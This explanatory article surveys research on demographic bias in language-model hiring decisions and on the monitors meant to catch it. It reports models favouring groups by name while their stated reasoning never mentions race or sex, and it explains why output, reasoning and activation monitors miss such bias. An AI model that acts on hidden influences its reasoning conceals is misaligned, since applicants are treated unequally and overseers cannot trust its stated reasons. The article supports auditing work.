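A split of 61 to 39 gives a test statistic of 4.41, above the usual cut-off of 3.84, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The employer would then know that the model favours one kind of name by about 2 percentage points, but not which of the 100 applicants it treated unfairly. *HALF* (2025) reports that changing only demographic cues changed 9.1% of decisions for Claude 4 and up to 37% for a small Llama model. A high rate does not by itself show bias, because it includes random changes in both directions.

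Some models can be set to choose the most likely word every time, which removes most of the randomness. Ul Haq and colleagues could not do this with the OpenAI models, which accept only the default setting when reasoning is switched on. A model with no randomness can still react to irrelevant edits. Laya, another model they tested, gave identical answers in all seven runs, but adding a single line with a name or a group pushed most candidates down by about one or two ranks, whatever the group. A monitor should therefore compare one name with another, rather than with no name, and use several names for each group.

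The order of the CVs also affects which one a model picks. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), all four models tested picked the stronger of two CVs significantly more often when it came second. A monitor that changes a name and also moves the CV could report the effect of position as bias.

### Realistic details bring back the gap

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed that a model can pass a simple paired test but fail a more realistic one. They used 111 real information technology CVs, with names and pronouns that signalled a Black or white man or woman. They tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3). Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

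With a simple prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was about 2 percentage points or less in the open models. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral's gap rose from 2 points to 11, and the commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. When the commercial models had to give brief reasons before answering, the gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in this last test, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.)

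The largest gaps averaged about 12 points across the four instructions and reached 15 for one combination of model, company and instruction. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Field experiments find the opposite for race, so a monitor that checks only for discrimination against Black applicants would miss these gaps. Karvonen and Marks suspected the diversity language in Meta's description, but deleting it made little difference.

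Stricter selection may explain part of the effect. With the simple prompt, the open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates, which left little room for a gap. With the realistic prompt they accepted between 40% and 83%, and Mistral, whose gap grew the most, also had the biggest drop in acceptance. The same slight preference changes more decisions when more candidates are close to the cut-off. An employer should therefore test the exact prompt it uses, at the acceptance rate it expects.

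### A biased ranking without a biased sentence

Karvonen and Marks also searched the written reasoning for any mention of race or sex. They used keywords and had GPT-4o read the reasoning of three commercial models in the conditions that produced a significant gap. Neither method found any mention. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet with its built-in reasoning switched on, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. The decision changed with the name for 63 CVs, and again the reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Some of these changes were probably random, with no influence of race or sex to mention, since a gap of 11 points needs only about 12 of 111 CVs to change in the same direction.

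For example, Claude 4 Sonnet read the same CV from a military IT specialist under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. It accepted Williams because her government experience was transferable, and rejected Baker partly because his experience was mainly in government. It noted the same weakness in the CV's presentation both times. Each assessment is reasonable on its own, and the different standards are visible only when the two are compared.

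Rankings can hide bias in the same way. Suppose there are two interview places, and the three best applicants deserve scores of 84, 80 and 79. If the model adds 2 points for the third applicant's name, that applicant scores 81 and takes the second applicant's place. The model might describe the second as having "solid experience but little cloud work" and the third as having "little cloud work but solid experience". Both descriptions are true, and neither mentions anyone's group.

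Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found this pattern in salary estimates. They gave five mostly older models 2,484 CVs, each in versions for men and women from six ethnic groups. Every model's average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the wording also differed, with men described as "decisive", for example, and women as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 CVs and four of the models, they varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. When the models were prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, the male name, title and pronouns alone raised the estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four. These three cues rarely had a detectable effect on how warm or assertive the written recommendation made the candidate sound.

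### Do newer models show the same pattern?

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) describes an automated search for biases that models act on but do not mention. One language model reads sample applications and proposes features that might affect decisions. Another writes two versions of each application, with and without the feature, and the model under test decides on both. The method reports a bias if McNemar's test finds that the feature has a significant effect on decisions and the tested model's reasoning cites the feature in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

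On a set of 1,336 hiring decisions, they found unmentioned biases in favor of women in five of seven models and in favor of Black candidates in five. The effects were about 3 to 5 points, smaller than Karvonen and Marks's largest gaps but in the same direction. The method also found that one model preferred Spanish speakers, although the job did not require Spanish. Someone testing by hand would have had to think of that feature first.

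Gao and colleagues compared 14 models released between 2023 and 2026, using 24,024 pairs of fictitious applications for each. GPT-3.5, the oldest, favoured white names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. Every later model either favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, or showed no significant racial gap. Most also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or sex.

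This result is less reassuring than it looks because the prompt didn't describe the company's culture or limit interviews, the details that produced gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. Ul Haq and colleagues used full job descriptions and a detailed scoring guide, and found that names had no significant effect on the scores or ranks from GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, though random variation in these models could hide a small bias. JEV, a more stable model that returns probabilities instead of text, did show significant effects. It scored applicants with Black names 0.24 points out of 100 higher than those with white names, and applicants with women's names 0.16 points higher than those with men's.

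The evidence therefore suggests that gaps have shrunk in some newer models, but not that they have disappeared. Which gender a model favours also depends on the task. A DeepSeek model favoured women by 2.1 points in Gao and colleagues' interview test, while the DeepSeek model in Keita and colleagues' follow-up estimated a 1.5% higher salary for an ordinary recruiter's male candidates. A monitor that checks only invitations to interview could miss unequal pay offers.

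Longer reasoning may not reduce bias. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) reports that reasoning created about five times as many unequal pairs as it removed. Chance could produce some of this imbalance. If 20 of 1,000 pairs start out unequal, reasoning can fix at most 20, while a random change in 5% of the other 980 would create 49 more.

### What three other monitors can detect

Paired testing at least doubles the number of calls, so an employer might prefer a monitor that checks each decision once. There are three places it could look:

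| What the monitor checks | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The output, for prejudiced wording | Insults, stereotypes and loaded descriptions | Bias in a score, a ranking or a yes-or-no answer |
| The stated reasoning | Decisions that the model justifies by group | Influences that the reasoning does not mention |
| Internal representations | Information about group that the output does not reveal | Whether that information changed the decision |

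A classifier that reads the output cannot detect bias if the output is only "no" or "72 out of 100". It is more useful for written recommendations, but it would have accepted both assessments of the military specialist.

A model that reads the reasoning has more text to judge. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) gives example instructions for such a model, which tell it to score demographic bias from 1 to 100, not to count the mere mention of a group as bias, and to return 1 if it finds no bias. Under these rules, Todd Baker's rejection would correctly score 1.

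Such a reader works best on models that openly discuss an applicant's group. Most models in Arcuschin and colleagues' tests did not, and Grok 4.1 Fast was the main exception. It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its responses to unaltered applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But a mention can also cause a false alarm, since Grok sometimes noted a loan applicant's background only to call it irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues' reader agreed with human judgements in 84% of cases about whether the reasoning cited a feature as a justification.

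*Value Leakage* (2026) distinguishes what a model discloses in its reasoning from what a monitor can detect in it. This suggests that a monitor would be more useful if it were given the reasoning for both versions of a CV. It could then detect that the same government experience counted in favour of one applicant and against the other. This would still require the second run, and repeated runs to rule out chance.

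Checking internal representations requires access to the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) averaged the activations for sentences from experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and, separately, for sentences from beginners. They used the difference between the two averages as a direction for expertise, and could then measure how far along it the model placed any person.

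To test whether this direction affects decisions, Fuentes and Mueller pushed the activations along it while three small open models judged CVs. The hiring rate of the smallest, Gemma-2-2B, rose from 50% to 75%, and a push the other way lowered it to 25%. They report that expertise scores differed between demographic groups even though hiring rates did not differ significantly. The evidence for race and sex is mixed, because the caption to one of their main charts reports no significant differences for either. In one model, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones. An alarm based on these scores alone could therefore be triggered by a difference that didn't affect anyone's application.

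### Editing internal representations

Karvonen and Marks went further and removed information about group from the activations. They gave each open model texts that differed in the person's race or sex, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference as a direction $u$. They then shifted each activation $v$ to the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along that direction:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

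Suppose texts about white people average 4 along the direction and texts about Black people average 10. The midpoint is 7, so an activation at 9 moves to 7 and otherwise stays the same. The researchers did this for every word and in every layer of the model, for race and sex together.

The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them. When CVs had a college affiliation instead of a name, the models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges, a gap that deleting names would not have reduced. The edit shrank this gap too, even though its directions came from other texts.

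The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by less than 0.5 points for Mistral and Gemma-2, by 1.1 for the larger Gemma-3 and by 3.7 for the smaller one. It also raised the smaller Gemma-3's acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0% in the realistic setting. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain the whole 13.5-point increase. If two equally large groups are 12 points apart, moving both to a rate between the old ones changes the average by at most 6 points. The edit probably also made this model more lenient towards everyone.

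An employer with an open model could use the edit as a monitor by running the model on each CV with and without the edit, and sending the decision to a person if the two results differ. The employer would not need to rewrite the CV. But with a model like the smaller Gemma-3, many of the differences would come from the general leniency.

### How users' names affected ChatGPT

The largest early use of paired testing on real requests involved chatbot users, not job applicants. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI studied the company's own chatbot, ChatGPT. ChatGPT can store a user's name, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15% of a user's chats. The researchers took 1.1 million English prompts from paying users, generated new answers under different names, and had a language model judge whether differences between the answers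 reflected a harmful stereotype.

Eloundou and colleagues correct for random variation when they measure stereotyping. Suppose a user asks for "ECE" projects, and ChatGPT suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name. If a woman and a man each make this request, in 25% of such pairs the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another 25%, the woman will get engineering and the man education. The researchers subtract the second rate from the first, which gives zero.

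They also had to correct the judge. When they showed it which answer went to which group, it labelled almost any difference as a stereotype, even after they swapped the groups. They therefore hid the groups and had it identify which answer would be stereotypical for each group. Its ratings then matched human ratings closely for gender but less well for race.

The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% across random prompts and highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 exceeded 2% when asked to write a story, while every other model stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers. A rate of 0.1% can still affect many people at ChatGPT's scale, and an average over all prompts can hide a problem in one task.

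According to OpenAI's summary, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, the study covered mainly English, two genders, four racial and ethnic groups and common US names. A later OpenAI study found political bias in fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses, The Decoder reports, but it doesn't update the findings about names. The newer evidence on hiring comes from outside researchers, who test invented or public CVs rather than employers' actual requests.

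### When the training data is unpublished

GPT-3.5's preference for white names resembles the preference that field experiments have found among human employers. The model may have learned it from text that reflects past discrimination, but outsiders can't check. Even for newer models, OpenAI publishes only general descriptions of the training data. The document that accompanies OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* describes "diverse datasets", including publicly available information from the internet.

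A later stage of training could also create or remove a gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave well reversed the preference for white names, but they did not test this. Eloundou and colleagues had better evidence for chatbots because they compared versions of the same model. Stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from ratings of its answers. The comparison shows that this stage of training matters, but not which examples were responsible.

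The size of a gap does not measure how skewed the training data was. Mistral's gap grew from 2 points to 11 when Karvonen and Marks changed the prompt, although its training data stayed the same. A paired test can therefore show that a name affected decisions under a particular prompt. To show that skewed data caused the effect, someone would have to change the data, retrain the model and repeat the test.
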